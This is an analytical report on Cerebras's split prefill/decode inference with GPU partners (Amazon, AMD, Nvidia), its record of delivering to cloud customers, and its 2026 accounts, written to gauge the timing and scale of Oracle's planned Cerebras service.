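Running prefill and decode on separate chips can help even when all the chips are the same. When one GPU runs both stages, a long new prompt delays the answers the GPU is already generating for other users. *DistServe* (Zhong, Liu et al., 2024) provided some of the first experimental evidence that separating the stages fixes this. Other groups were developing similar systems at the time.

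The researchers, from Peking University, the AI company StepFun and the University of California San Diego, first ran a 13-billion-parameter model on one Nvidia A100. The GPU could handle 1.6 requests a second while meeting its latency targets for the first token and for each later token in 90% of cases. A GPU that did only prefill could handle 5.6 requests a second, and one that did only decode could handle 10. Two prefill GPUs and one decode GPU could therefore handle 10 requests a second together, or 3.3 per GPU, about twice as many as a GPU doing both jobs.

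They then built a full system, DistServe, on 32 A100s and tested it on chat, code completion and summarization with models of 13, 66 and 175 billion parameters. DistServe set how many GPUs each stage got and how the model was divided among them. Compared with existing systems, it handled up to 7.4 times as many requests per GPU, or met latency targets up to 12.6 times as strict.

Those are the best cases. Splitting handled between 2 and 5.7 times as many requests as the serving program vLLM. Zhong and colleagues set the latency targets themselves. For chat with the 66-billion-parameter model, they allowed up to 0.15 seconds for each token after the first. That is about seven tokens a second, far slower than anything Cerebras sells. They expected splitting to help less when nobody is waiting for the answers, or when an operator has only a few GPUs.

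The cloud company Cloudflare has since reported a similar benefit with real customers in *Building the foundation for running extra-large language models*. After it switched to split inference on the same number of GPUs, the 90th-percentile time per token (90% of measurements were faster) fell from about 100 milliseconds to between 20 and 30, even as traffic grew.

Both results come from GPUs working with other GPUs, so they support the general idea but can't show how much a wafer adds. They also give little evidence about the effect of the network, because DistServe avoided sending the cache between servers. It put matching parts of the prefill and decode systems inside the same server, where Nvidia's NVLink connections are very fast, and moving the cache took less than 0.1% of the total time. A Cerebras machine is a separate computer from the GPU server, so the cache has to travel over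 a data center network.

### Moving the cache

The size of the cache depends on the model's design. Take a model with 80 layers that stores keys and values for 8 attention heads in each layer, with 128 numbers per head and two bytes per number. Llama 3.3 70B has this shape. Each token then needs:

2 (key and value) × 80 × 8 × 128 × 2 bytes = 327,680 bytes, or about 0.33 megabytes

A 100,000-token prompt, typical for a coding agent, produces a cache of about 33 gigabytes. Moving it over a network link that carries 50 gigabytes a second would take 0.66 seconds, longer than the 0.25 seconds a Cerebras machine needs to write a 500-token answer at 2,000 tokens a second. The total of 0.91 seconds would still be less than the 2.7 seconds a GPU service needs to write the same answer at 184 tokens a second.

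An operator can hide much of the transfer time because the GPUs finish the cache one layer at a time and can send the early layers while they work on the later ones. Agents also repeat most of their prompt from one call to the next, so if the decode machines have kept the earlier cache, the GPUs only have to send the new part. For a call that adds 2,000 tokens, that part is about 0.66 gigabytes and takes 13 milliseconds to send.

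Storing the cache is the harder problem. GPUs can take over prefill, but the finished cache still has to sit in SRAM during decode. At 33 gigabytes, one user's cache would fill three quarters of a wafer. In practice it would be spread over the four wafers that hold the model. Together they have 176 gigabytes of SRAM, and the model's weights take up 140, so there is room for one such user. Each additional user with a prompt of that length would need most of another wafer.

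Storing the cache in one byte per number instead of two would halve its size, and newer model designs shrink it further. *How we deploy Trillion-parameter frontier models on Cerebras* (Chieng, 2026) gives the example of Kimi K3, an open model with about 3 trillion parameters. Only 24 of its 93 layers store keys and values for every token, while the other 69 keep a small record whose size doesn't grow with the prompt.

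At 4 bits per weight, each layer takes about 16 gigabytes. Cerebras can fit two of the 69 compact layers on a wafer, but gives each of the other 24 its own wafer, which leaves 28 gigabytes on each of those wafers for users' caches. Chieng puts the total at 59 wafers, which would fill 20 CS-4 racks and draw about 2.6 megawatts, not counting GPUs for prefill.

### Cerebras's fivefold figure

In November 2026, Cerebras reported that splitting prefill and decode had raised its throughput per megawatt fivefold with no loss of output speed. Talpade describes the test, run on 14 November on a shared public service for gpt-oss-120B. Cerebras added AMD Instinct GPUs for prefill and kept decode on its CS-3s. The published chart covers a little over four hours in total, including time before and after the change.

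This is a measurement on customers' traffic, which makes it better evidence than a forecast. But Cerebras compared the combined system only with Cerebras machines alone, so the result shows that GPUs make a Cerebras service more efficient, not that the combination is more efficient than an ordinary GPU service.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a megawatt of Cerebras machines generates 1 million tokens a second and a megawatt of GPUs generates 10 million, though more slowly for each user. A fivefold improvement would bring the Cerebras service to 5 million, still half the GPU total. Feldman described a similar starting point on an August 2026 earnings call, telling investors that Cerebras's machines combine very high speed with moderate throughput, while GPUs reach high throughput only at low speeds (杨, 2026, *Cerebras电话会*). A customer who cares only about cost per token may therefore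 still do better with GPUs.

Moving prefill to GPUs frees only the time the CS-3s spent on it, so a fivefold gain implies that prefill was taking up about 80% of their time (1 − 1/5), and more once the GPUs' own electricity is counted. If prefill took up only 20%, the gain could not exceed 1.25 times. This is a rough inference, because separating the stages may also have let Cerebras put more users on each machine. Still, a customer with short prompts and long answers should expect much less than a fivefold improvement.

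The result comes from one Saturday afternoon and one fairly small model. Talpade gives it only as a ratio, without the number of GPUs, the length of the prompts or the wait for the first token. The wait matters because any delay from the transfer would add to it. Artificial Analysis recorded about 1.6 seconds to the first token of the answer on Cerebras's service for this model in August and 2.15 seconds in late November. A transfer delay could have caused the increase, but so could heavier traffic or longer reasoning.

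### The designs with Amazon, AMD and Nvidia

Cerebras had been promising a fivefold gain since March, with different partners and different units.

| Prefill hardware | Network link | Claimed gain over Cerebras machines alone | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Trainium | Elastic Fabric Adapter | 5 times the fast-token capacity in the same hardware footprint | Forecast, March 2026 |
| AMD Helios racks | Not named at the announcement | Up to 5 times the tokens per second per watt | Computer modelling, July 2026 |
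| AMD Instinct GPUs on Cerebras's cloud | KVPortal | 5 times the throughput per megawatt | Measurement, November 2026 |
| Nvidia GB300 NVL72 | KVPortal over Ethernet | None published | Announced December 2026 |

In the Amazon design, the company's own AI chip, Trainium, computes the cache and sends it to a CS-3 over Amazon's Elastic Fabric Adapter network. Amazon (2026) plans to sell the combined system through Bedrock, and Cerebras expects it to be available there in early 2027. The machines will run on Amazon's Nitro system, which isolates customers' workloads from each other.

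Amazon will also offer Cerebras machines that run both stages. Although the company has reason to promote the split, Cerebras (2026) considers this older arrangement "still ideal" for most customers, whose traffic mixes long and short prompts. It recommends the split for large, stable workloads.

The AMD partnership followed in July. According to a footnote in the announcement by AMD (2026), the two companies modelled the gain for Kimi 2.6, a model with a trillion parameters, at a comparable speed per user. The model in the November measurement was about an eighth of that size. Cerebras also identified the GPUs in that test only as AMD Instinct, so it isn't clear whether they were in Helios racks. The modelled and measured gains were the same multiple despite such different conditions, which is reassuring if the modelling was sound but could also be a coincidence.

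Nvidia joined on 1 December 2026, in a multiyear deal. The companies didn't disclose its financial terms, according to The News International's *NVIDIA and Cerebras team up on disaggregated AI inference for agents* (2026). The first version pairs GB300 NVL72 racks with CS-3s, and two pieces of software connect them:

- **Dynamo**, Nvidia's open-source scheduler, decides where each request goes. It can send a request to a machine that already holds part of its cache, and can move caches that aren't in use to cheaper memory.
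- **KVPortal**, which Cerebras wrote, runs on the Nvidia GPUs and sends the cache to the wafers. It uses remote direct memory access, which lets one computer write straight into another's memory without going through the main processor of either.

Nvidia and Cerebras plan to extend the design to Vera Rubin racks and to the CS-4 and CS-5 in 2027. They are also exploring NVLink Fusion, which would open Nvidia's fast internal connections to other companies' chips. This could considerably shorten the transfer from the GPUs to the Cerebras machines, but it is still far from being a product.

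The companies expect the combined system to be available on Cerebras's cloud by the end of 2026, and say installation has begun in some customers' data centers. They promise more throughput per megawatt but haven't published a figure. GeekRadar points out that the fivefold result came from AMD's GPUs and that there is no equivalent result for Nvidia's. It therefore shouldn't be attributed to the Nvidia partnership, although Nvidia's GB300 should be at least as good at prefill as the AMD chips Oracle rents out today.

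### Keeping both groups busy

An operator has to decide how many GPUs to buy for each Cerebras machine, and the right ratio changes with the traffic. In the DistServe example, two prefill GPUs kept one decode GPU fully occupied at 10 requests a second. If the prompts became twice as long, each prefill GPU would handle about 2.8 requests a second instead of 5.6. Together they would pass on about 5.6 requests a second, and the decode GPU would be idle 44% of the time.

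Cloudflare found that the balance of prompts and answers changed drastically after it opened a model to the public, and had to retune its system. Misjudging that balance would cost more with Cerebras machines, because the idle hardware would be the expensive part. The Nvidia design partly protects an operator with too many GPUs, who can move the surplus to other work. An operator with too few could move some of the prefill back to the wafers, but would lose the efficiency it had gained.

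Nancy Zheng, who leads inference engineering at Cerebras, listed the ratio as an open design question in material for a November 2026 talk at QCon San Francisco, a software conference. She called the link between the machines the most critical part of the system. Failures are another difficulty. When each machine handles whole requests, a breakdown affects only the users on that machine. Zhong and colleagues warned that in a split system, one failed decode machine could hold up every prefill machine that feeds it.

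### Whether Oracle will use the design

Neither Oracle nor Cerebras appears to have said that the OCI service will use split inference. Cerebras' *The GPU Is Being Split in Half* (2026) comes closest, listing Oracle among cloud companies moving toward it. Cerebras published it in March, seven months before the Oracle announcement, and gave no details. The mention could just as well refer to Oracle's Nvidia systems.

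Later evidence doesn't settle whether Oracle will offer the split system. In November, Talpade named Amazon, Fireworks AI, Gimlet Labs and General Compute as partners with early access to it. The list didn't include Oracle, but it wasn't complete, and Cerebras was already inviting more partners. Cerebras plans to install the system across hundreds of megawatts, in its own cloud and at partners' sites, by the end of 2027. Oracle's launch falls within that period.

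The design would suit Oracle's equipment well. Oracle already rents out Vera Rubin racks, the Nvidia system on the 2027 roadmap, and also has AMD GPUs. Its large GPU clusters use the same kind of direct memory access over Ethernet that KVPortal needs. In August, Feldman argued to investors that companies with large GPU fleets could get more from their GPUs by pairing some of them with Cerebras machines.

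Oracle would also have two software options. Cerebras offers a complete package, including the scheduler and prefill software, for partners that want to launch quickly. Partners that want more control can take only the decode software and KVPortal and connect them to their own systems. The second option comes with a simulated Cerebras machine, so Oracle's engineers could start work before any hardware arrived.

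Finding a suitable data center may be a bigger obstacle. The GPUs and the Cerebras machines have to share a fast local network, so Oracle can't pair Cerebras machines in one region with spare GPUs in another. It would need a site with both enough free GPUs and the cooler water that CS-3s require. Many of Oracle's GPUs are already committed to customers such as OpenAI, and Oracle can't separately rent out the GPUs it assigns to prefill.

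Oracle could also split inference without Cerebras by running decode on Nvidia's Groq 3 LPX beside a Vera Rubin rack. Nvidia licensed the underlying design from Groq in December 2025, according to CRN's *Nvidia Puts Groq LPU, Vera CPU And Bluefield-4 DPU* (2026). Nvidia has a commercial interest in both pairings, but probably earns more when it sells both halves.

If Oracle starts with a small number of Cerebras machines, it will probably run both prefill and decode on them. Its intended customers will send very different kinds of prompts, which favors keeping both stages on the same machines. An AI lab that reserved many machines for one steady workload would be a more natural first user of the split design.

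## What happened at other Cerebras customers

Cerebras has a mixed record of delivering on time. OpenAI had a product running on Cerebras machines about a month after the companies announced their deal, but the first large block of capacity it ordered is late. Amazon's service was due to open around May 2026, and Cerebras now expects it in the first quarter of 2027.

| Customer | Way of selling | Announced | Promised start | State in early December 2026 | Disclosed size |
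|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Core42 | Resold service | 28 August 2025 | Same day | Opened on the day of the announcement | None |
| OpenAI | Rented capacity, at least at first | 14 January 2026 | In stages, 2026 to 2028 | In use, with the first stage behind schedule | 750 megawatts, more than $20 billion |
| Amazon | Cloud company's service, in its own data centers | 13 March 2026 | "Next couple of months" | Now expected in the first quarter of 2027 | None |
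| General Compute | Machines sold to a cloud company | 29 September 2026 | First quarter of 2027 | Not yet open | None |
| Oracle | Apparently the same as Amazon | 27 October 2026 | Calendar year 2027 | Not yet open | None |
| Microsoft | Unclear | 12 November 2026 | Revenue from the first quarter of 2027 | Details due in 2027 | None |

### Three ways of selling

Cerebras sells its computing in three ways, which differ mainly in who has to find a building and electricity for the machines.

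A customer can buy Cerebras machines and install them in its own data center. According to Cerebras' first-quarter *Form 10-Q* (2026), this suits organisations that need full control of their data and equipment. Cerebras can also run the machines for the customer for a fee. It generally records the revenue from a sale when the machines ship or arrive.

Customers can instead rent capacity in Cerebras's own cloud. They can either reserve machines or buy tokens, paying for the tokens in advance or as they use them. Cerebras says many customers start with tokens and reserve machines once their traffic grows.

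Customers can also buy Cerebras inference through another cloud company. Cerebras was selling inference through Amazon's and Microsoft's online marketplaces before it announced larger deals with either company. A marketplace lets customers order and pay through an account they already have, and the machines can stay wherever Cerebras keeps them. For its new service, Amazon will instead install the machines in its own data centers and offer them through Bedrock.

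Oracle's plan looks most like Amazon's. Both companies will sell access to Cerebras machines in their own buildings, so they probably have to buy or lease them. In June 2026, Cerebras gave Amazon a warrant, a right to buy up to 2.7 million Cerebras shares at $100 each. Amazon earns 90% of that right only as its payments to Cerebras pass certain thresholds within five years. Cerebras therefore expects Amazon itself to pay, though the warrant doesn't specify whether the payments are for machines, rent or a share of customers' fees. Oracle and Cerebras have not announced a similar warrant.

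### OpenAI

Cerebras (2026) announced in January that OpenAI would deploy 750 megawatts of Cerebras systems in stages, beginning that year. The stages run through 2028, and Cerebras will host the machines, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Signs $10 Billion Deal With Cerebras for AI Computing* (2026). 750 megawatts would power about 28,000 CS-3s at 27 kilowatts each, not counting cooling and other equipment.

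Bloomberg's sources valued Cerebras's deal with OpenAI at more than $10 billion. By June, Cerebras was valuing it at more than $20 billion, but OpenAI had still committed to buy only 750 megawatts of capacity. The higher value is therefore poor evidence that the order grew. Bloomberg's figure was a minimum, and the later one may include more of the costs.

OpenAI has an option to order another 1.25 gigawatts for deployment by the end of 2030, which would bring the total to 2 gigawatts. In its accounts for the end of 2025, Cerebras did not treat it as probable that OpenAI would earn the shares tied to this extra capacity.

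OpenAI put the machines to use quickly. In February 2026 it released Codex-Spark, a coding model that runs on Cerebras hardware, as a research preview for ChatGPT Pro subscribers, according to Sacra, a private-company research firm. Limiting the preview to one of the more expensive plans probably kept traffic low. OpenAI later chose Cerebras as a launch partner for GPT-5.6 Sol, Cerebras (2026) reported in August. That was a much more demanding test, and it is good evidence that Cerebras can adapt a leading lab's large model to its machines and serve it to paying customers.

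The quick start followed long preparation, as engineers from OpenAI and Cerebras had met frequently since 2017. The companies signed the contract in December 2025, some weeks before announcing it. OpenAI also lent Cerebras about $1 billion in January, which Cerebras is repaying largely in computing services. By the end of March, Cerebras had repaid about $22 million this way, so OpenAI was already using some capacity, though very little compared with what it had ordered.

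Delivering capacity in bulk has been harder. In November, Feldman said the first stage was behind schedule because contracts for data center space had been delayed, according to 新浪财经 (2026), a Chinese financial news service. He blamed industry-wide shortages of land and power and said chip manufacturing was not the cause, according to Reuters' *Cerebras shares surge as profit surprise, forecast raise ease AI spending worries* (2026).

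Feldman has a reason to prefer that explanation, because a manufacturing problem would worry every customer. But the explanation fits what happened earlier in the year. *Cerebras stock falls as a building shortage bites* (Dina, 2026) reported in June that a shortage of data center space was already reducing Cerebras's profit margins. In the first half of 2026, Cerebras also signed leases committing it to about $3.9 billion in rent for additional data center capacity.

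Feldman's reassurances about the schedule have been unreliable. In August he told investors that the effort to secure data centers had been very successful, with more than 600 megawatts running or due by the end of 2027, according to 杨. Three months later he acknowledged the OpenAI delay. Neither company appears to have disclosed how late the first stage is or how many megawatts are running. Cerebras's adjusted revenue from all its cloud and service customers was $144.9 million in the third quarter, so most of a $20 billion deployment must still be ahead.

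This delay may affect Oracle less than it affects OpenAI, because Oracle has its own data centers. If Cerebras can build machines faster than it can find places to put them, a customer with space and electricity becomes more attractive. But Oracle has had construction and power problems at some of its sites.

The OpenAI contract might account for some of Oracle's Cerebras machines. OpenAI can choose how it receives its capacity, and only the initial part will definitely be in Cerebras's cloud. OpenAI already runs models in Oracle's data centers, so it could ask for later machines to go there, though nobody has announced such a plan. Those machines would count towards the 750 megawatts and would not add to Cerebras's total orders.

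### Amazon

Amazon is the most useful comparison for Oracle, and its launch has been delayed. Amazon's press release of 13 March 2026 promised a launch on Bedrock "in the next couple of months", or by about the middle of May. On an August earnings call, Feldman said general availability would come in the first quarter of 2027. If the service meets that date, it will open between seven and a half and ten and a half months late.

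Amazon and Cerebras announced the service before they had a final contract. On 23 June, Cerebras told investors about a "newly signed definitive agreement" to put its machines in Amazon's data centers, according to a summary in MarketBeat's *Cerebras Systems Q1 2026 Earnings Call Transcript* (2026). The companies must have had some understanding in March, but they were still settling terms after the service should have opened. This is a reason to ask whether Oracle's agreement with Cerebras is final.

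Neither Amazon nor Cerebras appears to have explained the delay. The contract is one likely cause. The engineering is another, since the companies have to connect Cerebras machines to Amazon's Trainium chips and fit both into Amazon's security system. A lack of data centers is a less obvious explanation for Amazon than for OpenAI, because Amazon runs its own. Oracle's data centers therefore won't guarantee that it launches on time.

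The date is for general availability, so Amazon could give selected customers access sooner. Amazon also promised to run open models and its own Nova models on Cerebras hardware "later this year", meaning 2026. It will probably miss that deadline too, unless it opens a preview in the next few weeks.

Cerebras did better with a date that depended on its own cloud. It expected to deploy split inference with GPUs in the fourth quarter of 2026, and did so in November. In a March release, Amazon had presented itself as the first cloud provider for Cerebras's split design. This is only one example, but it suggests that Cerebras can move faster when it doesn't have to fit its machines into another company's cloud.

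On 1 December, Amazon unveiled an alternative to Cerebras: Trainium3SR, a version of its own AI chip for faster inference (Dotson, 2026, *AWS unveils Trainium3SR to bring faster inference*). Amazon can sell both, and nothing suggests that it has dropped Cerebras. But some customers who would have tried Cerebras in mid-2026 may now compare it with a chip that Amazon has more reason to promote. A late launch at Oracle would carry a similar risk, because Oracle also plans to offer SambaNova's chips and could add Nvidia's Groq-based machine.

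### Microsoft, Core42 and General Compute

Cerebras announced its Microsoft deal with its third-quarter results on 12 November. Feldman said the companies had signed it in October and that revenue should begin in the first quarter of 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Cerebras Core Revenue Beats Forecasts as Microsoft Deal Could Add 2027 Sales* (2026). Reuters describes the agreement as a cloud deal, with details to follow next year. Microsoft might resell Cerebras inference to Azure customers or use the capacity for its own products.

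Cerebras may start recording revenue from Microsoft before the service launches. If Microsoft buys machines, Cerebras can record revenue when they arrive, perhaps months before anyone outside Microsoft can use them. If Microsoft rents capacity in Cerebras's data centers, revenue and use would begin at about the same time.

Wheatley (2026), in *Surging AI chip revenue and Microsoft deal boost Cerebras Systems stock*, points out that Cerebras's backlog rose only from $25 billion to $26 billion by the end of the third quarter, which did little to ease concerns that its deals with cloud companies are small. But that backlog couldn't have included the Microsoft deal, because the quarter ended on 30 September and the companies signed in October. It probably didn't include the Oracle deal either, since the companies announced it on 27 October. The next backlog figure will be better evidence of the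 size of both deals.

Core42 is the only cloud company here that opened its service on the day it was announced. On 28 August 2025, it began selling OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B on Cerebras hardware through Compass, its interface for developers. Cerebras published the prices and a link to the service in the press release announcing it.

Oracle can't expect to match that, because Core42 belongs to G42, a longtime Cerebras customer, and the two companies were adding one model to an existing relationship. But the launch shows what a finished announcement includes. It named a model, gave a price and provided an address where customers could sign up, while Oracle's announcement did none of these things.

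General Compute, a small cloud company that specialises in AI chips other than GPUs, plans to open its Cerebras service in the first quarter of 2027, three to six months after announcing it. General Compute finances and operates the machines itself. It recently arranged to borrow up to $400 million from Upper90, but hasn't said how much of that will go to Cerebras. If lenders are willing to fund purchases of Cerebras machines, Oracle or one of its customers might be able to borrow to buy them too.

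### What the dates suggest for Oracle

If Amazon's service opens on its current schedule, it will open nine and a half to twelve and a half months after it was announced. If Oracle takes the same time, it would launch between mid-August and mid-November 2027, which is within its target.

The estimated launch date is earlier if we count from Amazon's final contract, since Amazon will have needed roughly six to nine months from then to launch. If Oracle had already signed a final contract when it announced its plan, the same interval would put its launch between early May and early August 2027.

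In August, two months before the Oracle announcement, Feldman told investors that talks with hyperscalers other than Amazon were going well. He expected the first revenue from them around the middle of 2027, with more in 2028 and later. Microsoft now seems likely to beat that forecast. If he also had Oracle in mind, Oracle might receive its first machines around mid-2027. It would then need time to test them. Oracle took about four months from receiving a Vera Rubin rack to selling the service.

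These estimates all point to the middle or second half of 2027, but they aren't independent, because each relies on dates from Cerebras. A service planned for May could slip by seven months and still open in 2027, while one planned for October could slip by only two. If Oracle is aiming for the end of June and slips by as much as Amazon has, its customers will wait until early or mid-2028.

Oracle's target is more cautious than Amazon's. Amazon promised a service within about two months, while Oracle allowed itself up to 14 months. Oracle may have learned from Amazon's experience, or it may have less of the work done.

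### Reliability

In August, Feldman told investors that Cerebras had needed millions of hours of running systems in production to reach the quality and reliability that very large customers expect. He gave no uptime figure, and the claim comes from the company selling the service.

OpenAI's decision to use Cerebras for GPT-5.6 Sol is more persuasive, because an unreliable supplier would damage OpenAI's own product. But OpenAI also offers the model through its ordinary service, so it may be able to move requests there when Cerebras machines fail. A smaller Oracle customer might not have that option.

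Artificial Analysis recorded a 0.7% failure rate for Cerebras in late November. At that rate, an agent that makes 50 calls would have about a 30% chance of at least one failure, if failures are independent (1 − 0.993^50 ≈ 0.296). Software can usually retry a failed call, but the retry uses up some of the time the faster chip saved.

Customers can also ask for a service-level agreement, a contract that sets minimum standards, such as for uptime, and usually gives them credit if the provider misses them. General Compute plans to sell its Cerebras capacity with such agreements. Oracle's customers would also benefit from knowing how many requests they may send each minute and how much notice they will get before Oracle withdraws a model, especially if they build an agent around it.

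### A small and selective group

Five other customers are too few to give a reliable average delay, and two of those deals were only months old in December 2026. The companies also chose which agreements to announce. If talks between Cerebras and a cloud company failed, there would probably be no press release, so the public cases may make Cerebras's record look better than it is.

Cerebras also has strong reasons to put OpenAI ahead of the other customers on the list when machines or engineers are scarce. OpenAI's order of 750 megawatts is larger than the roughly 600 that Cerebras had secured by August for all its cloud customers. OpenAI has also lent Cerebras about $1 billion and holds a warrant for up to 33.4 million shares, about 12 times as many as Amazon's. It earns part of that warrant as Cerebras delivers capacity. This could become a problem for Oracle in 2027, when Cerebras will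 be trying to catch up on OpenAI's order while launching services with Amazon, Microsoft and General Compute.

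## Cerebras's accounts and share price

Serving all of these customers at once will be expensive, because Cerebras has to build and house many of the machines before they bring in any revenue. Its results for the third quarter of 2026, published on 12 November, help show whether it can afford this. They are less useful for assessing the Oracle deal, because the quarter ended almost four weeks before the companies announced it.

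### Revenue and margins

Cerebras reported revenue of $210.8 million under GAAP (generally accepted accounting principles, the standard American rules), 55% more than a year earlier, according to 24/7 Wall St. Core revenue, the company's own adjusted figure, was $230.9 million, up 70%.

| Third quarter of 2026 | GAAP | Core |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud and other services | $141.9 million | $144.9 million |
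| Hardware | $68.9 million | $86.0 million |
| Total | $210.8 million | $230.9 million |

Under GAAP, cloud revenue rose 265% in a year, while hardware revenue fell 29%, from $96.8 million. The GAAP and core measures gave the same total revenue a year earlier, $135.7 million, so core hardware revenue probably fell by only about 11%.

Cerebras's managers warned investors in August that hardware revenue also swings with delivery dates, 杨 reports. If Oracle buys Cerebras's machines, a jump in hardware revenue in 2027 could be an early sign that the machines are on their way, but it could equally come from Microsoft or General Compute.

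The core operating margin, the profit from running the business as a share of core revenue, was −14%. Cerebras had forecast about −24%, Wheatley reports. That is still an operating loss of about $32 million. Yet Cerebras made a core net profit of $29.8 million, according to 证券时报's *发布利好，英伟达竞争对手，盘后暴涨超18%* (2026). The difference of about $62 million must have come from outside the company's operations, most likely as interest on the money from its share sale. On $6.38 billion, $62 million a quarter would be a return of about 3.9% a year. The core profit therefore doesn't show that revenue from machines and computing covers the cost of running the business yet.

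Gross margin is the share of revenue left after the direct costs of making the machines and running the cloud. 第一财经's *Cerebras Systems第三财季核心营收为2.309亿美元 高于预估* (2026) gives 20% for the quarter, against an expected 35.7%, without stating the accounting basis of either figure. The 20% is almost certainly GAAP. Subtracting operating expenses of $266.2 million from the gross profit this implies leaves an operating loss of about $224 million, and adding the same $62 million of other income gives roughly the GAAP loss that Cerebras reported. The 35.7% may be a forecast of the core margin, which Cerebras had expected to be 38% to 40%. If so, part of the shortfall comes from comparing two different measures.

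Cerebras expects a much better fourth quarter, with core revenue of $310 million to $330 million and a core gross margin of 47% to 49%. Analysts had forecast $271 million and 42.1%, according to EconoTimes. For the whole of 2026, the company now expects core revenue of $940 million to $960 million, up from $880 million to $890 million in August. That forecast depends on earning about a third of the year's revenue in the last three months, so another delay in opening data centers could hurt results.

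Cerebras also aims to triple its revenue in 2027, which would take it to about $2.85 billion. Analysts were already expecting $2.92 billion.

### Warrants and the 67-cent loss

Much of the difference between the two sets of figures comes from the share warrants that Cerebras has given customers such as OpenAI and Amazon. Accounting rules treat a warrant given to a customer as a discount. If a customer earns a warrant worth $15 million by paying $100 million in cash for computing, Cerebras reports $85 million of revenue.

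These deductions came to $36.4 million in the third quarter. Core revenue adds them back and leaves out some pass-through revenue, which customers pay to cover certain infrastructure costs. The published totals imply that this pass-through revenue was about $16 million (210.8 + 36.4 − 230.9).

Core revenue is the better measure of how much customers are buying, but each new share issued under a warrant reduces existing shareholders' portion of the company. The third-quarter deduction for warrants was equivalent to an average discount of about 15% across all of Cerebras's customers, so the discount must have been larger for the customers that hold warrants. Oracle and Cerebras haven't announced a warrant for Oracle. If Oracle does have one, its purchases will add less to GAAP revenue than it pays.

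Cerebras reported a GAAP loss of 67 cents a share. Analysts had forecast a loss of 14 cents, but their forecast was for adjusted earnings, which leave out warrants and the shares that Cerebras gives its employees as pay. 24/7 Wall St. treated the difference as a 372% miss, although the two figures aren't comparable.

InTickers' *Cerebras Systems Inc. (CBRS) Stock Analysis* lists roughly 243 million shares for the company, a figure that can be used to work out the adjusted result.

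| | Total | Per share |
|---|---|---|
| GAAP loss | About −$163 million | −67 cents |
| Add back employees' stock pay | $155.1 million | 64 cents |
| Add back customer warrants | $36.4 million | 15 cents |
| Adjusted profit | About $29 million | 12 cents |

EconoTimes also gives adjusted earnings of 12 cents a share, so Cerebras beat the forecast by 26 cents. Wheatley warned that the loss and the forecast weren't comparable, but wrongly said the 67-cent loss excluded stock-based compensation, which it includes.

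Analysts' revenue forecast of $214.7 million raises the same problem. GAAP revenue fell just short of the forecast and core revenue beat it by about 8%, but the forecast closely matches Cerebras's own guidance for core revenue. The gap had been even wider in the August results. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Cerebras Systems Q2 2026* (2026) compared a GAAP loss of $2.98 a share with a forecast loss of 18 cents, and attributed almost all of the loss to $377 million of stock pay.

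Stock pay is still a real expense, because without it Cerebras would have to offer its engineers more cash. In the third quarter it equaled 74% of GAAP revenue. It matters more to shareholders than to Oracle's customers, though, because it doesn't use up money that Cerebras needs to build machines.

### Looking for Oracle in the backlog

Cerebras's backlog, its contracted revenue not yet earned, rose from $25.4 billion at the end of June to $26.1 billion at the end of September. Cerebras also earned up to $0.2 billion of its backlog during the quarter, so it must have added between $0.7 billion and $0.9 billion of new contracts.

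The timing of the quarter is one reason to doubt Wheatley's suggestion that the small rise points to small deals with cloud companies. Another is that a signed deal with a cloud company can be missing from the backlog altogether. Amazon signed its final contract in June. In August, Cerebras's managers told investors that the $25.4 billion backlog included nothing from Amazon or any other hyperscaler, 杨 reports.

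The probable reason is that backlog counts only what a customer has firmly committed to buy. If Amazon can order machines as it needs them, or pays according to use, its future spending doesn't count until it places an order. Oracle may have a similar contract. The next backlog figure, which InTickers expects around 12 February 2027, may not show how large Oracle's deal is either. A small rise could mean that the deal is small, or that it is large but has no guaranteed minimum, and a big rise could be due to Microsoft.

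24/7 Wall St.'s summary of the results names Oracle and repeats the 2027 date, but gives no value for the deal. It also mentions "commercial wins with two additional hyperscalers" without naming them, so it isn't clear whether Oracle is one of the two.

In August, before the Oracle announcement, Cerebras already planned to "more than triple" its revenue in 2027, which meant at least $2.66 billion based on the 2026 forecast at the time. In November, after signing a deal with Microsoft and announcing the Oracle plan, it aimed for about $2.85 billion. The higher forecast for 2026 explains the whole increase.

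Older contracts could also cover most of that target. Claw Times, citing CNBC, reports that Cerebras had a backlog of $24.6 billion at the end of 2025 and expected to earn 15% of it during 2026 and 2027. That share comes to $3.7 billion, and the company's core revenue targets for the two years total about $3.8 billion. The comparison is rough because the schedule predates OpenAI's delay and core revenue follows different rules from backlog. But Cerebras doesn't seem to need much revenue from Oracle to reach its 2027 target, which would fit a small first order or a larger one delivered mostly in 2028.

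An Oracle order could be large enough to be useful to Oracle's customers and still barely increase Cerebras's backlog. OpenAI's contract works out at about $27 million a megawatt. At that rate, ten megawatts for Oracle would add $270 million, about 1% of the backlog. Oracle would probably pay less per megawatt if it bought only the machines and supplied the buildings and electricity itself.

### Finding room for the machines

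Cerebras's cloud can grow only as fast as the company finds places to put its machines. Dina reports that in June Feldman called buildings "the limiting factor".

By November, Cerebras had secured 700 megawatts for delivery by the end of 2027, about 100 more than in August. InTickers describes this as gross capacity, which usually includes electricity for cooling and other equipment. As an illustration, if those took up a fifth of the total, 560 megawatts would remain for the computers. Contracted space also needs more work before it becomes a working data center, as OpenAI's first stage has shown.

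The shortage cuts into profit margins because Cerebras has been renting back some of its own systems to get more capacity. Its finance chief, Bob Komin, said in June that this would lower the core cloud gross margin by 10 to 15 percentage points for the rest of 2026, according to Quartz (2026). Komin's long-term target for the company's gross margin is at least 60%.

Installing the machines in Oracle's buildings would avoid this problem. A hundred CS-3s draw about 2.7 megawatts. To run them in its own cloud, Cerebras has to find a site, lease it, fit it out and wait for customers to use the machines. If Oracle bought them, it would provide the space, electricity and cooling. That would also leave more capacity at Cerebras's own sites for OpenAI and others.

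In return, Cerebras would give up the fees it could have earned from those machines over several years. It would also rely more on hardware sales, where 证券时报 reports that margins are under pressure. Feldman still sees an opportunity in hardware because GPUs are expensive and buyers have to wait a long time for them.

How much this helps depends on the size of the order. Ten megawatts at Oracle would add only 1.4% to the 700 megawatts that Cerebras has secured.

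### Dependence on OpenAI and the search for money

OpenAI's contract probably makes up about three quarters of Cerebras's backlog. According to 杨, Cerebras expects OpenAI's share of its revenue to decline gradually. That share may rise first, because most of the capacity OpenAI ordered hasn't opened yet. Sacra cites a Morgan Stanley projection that Cerebras's revenue will reach $8 billion in 2028, driven mainly by OpenAI.

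If OpenAI cut back, Oracle's customers would face less competition for machines, but Cerebras would have much less money to develop new chips and adapt new models. A company that had built its software around the Oracle service would then depend on a weakened supplier.

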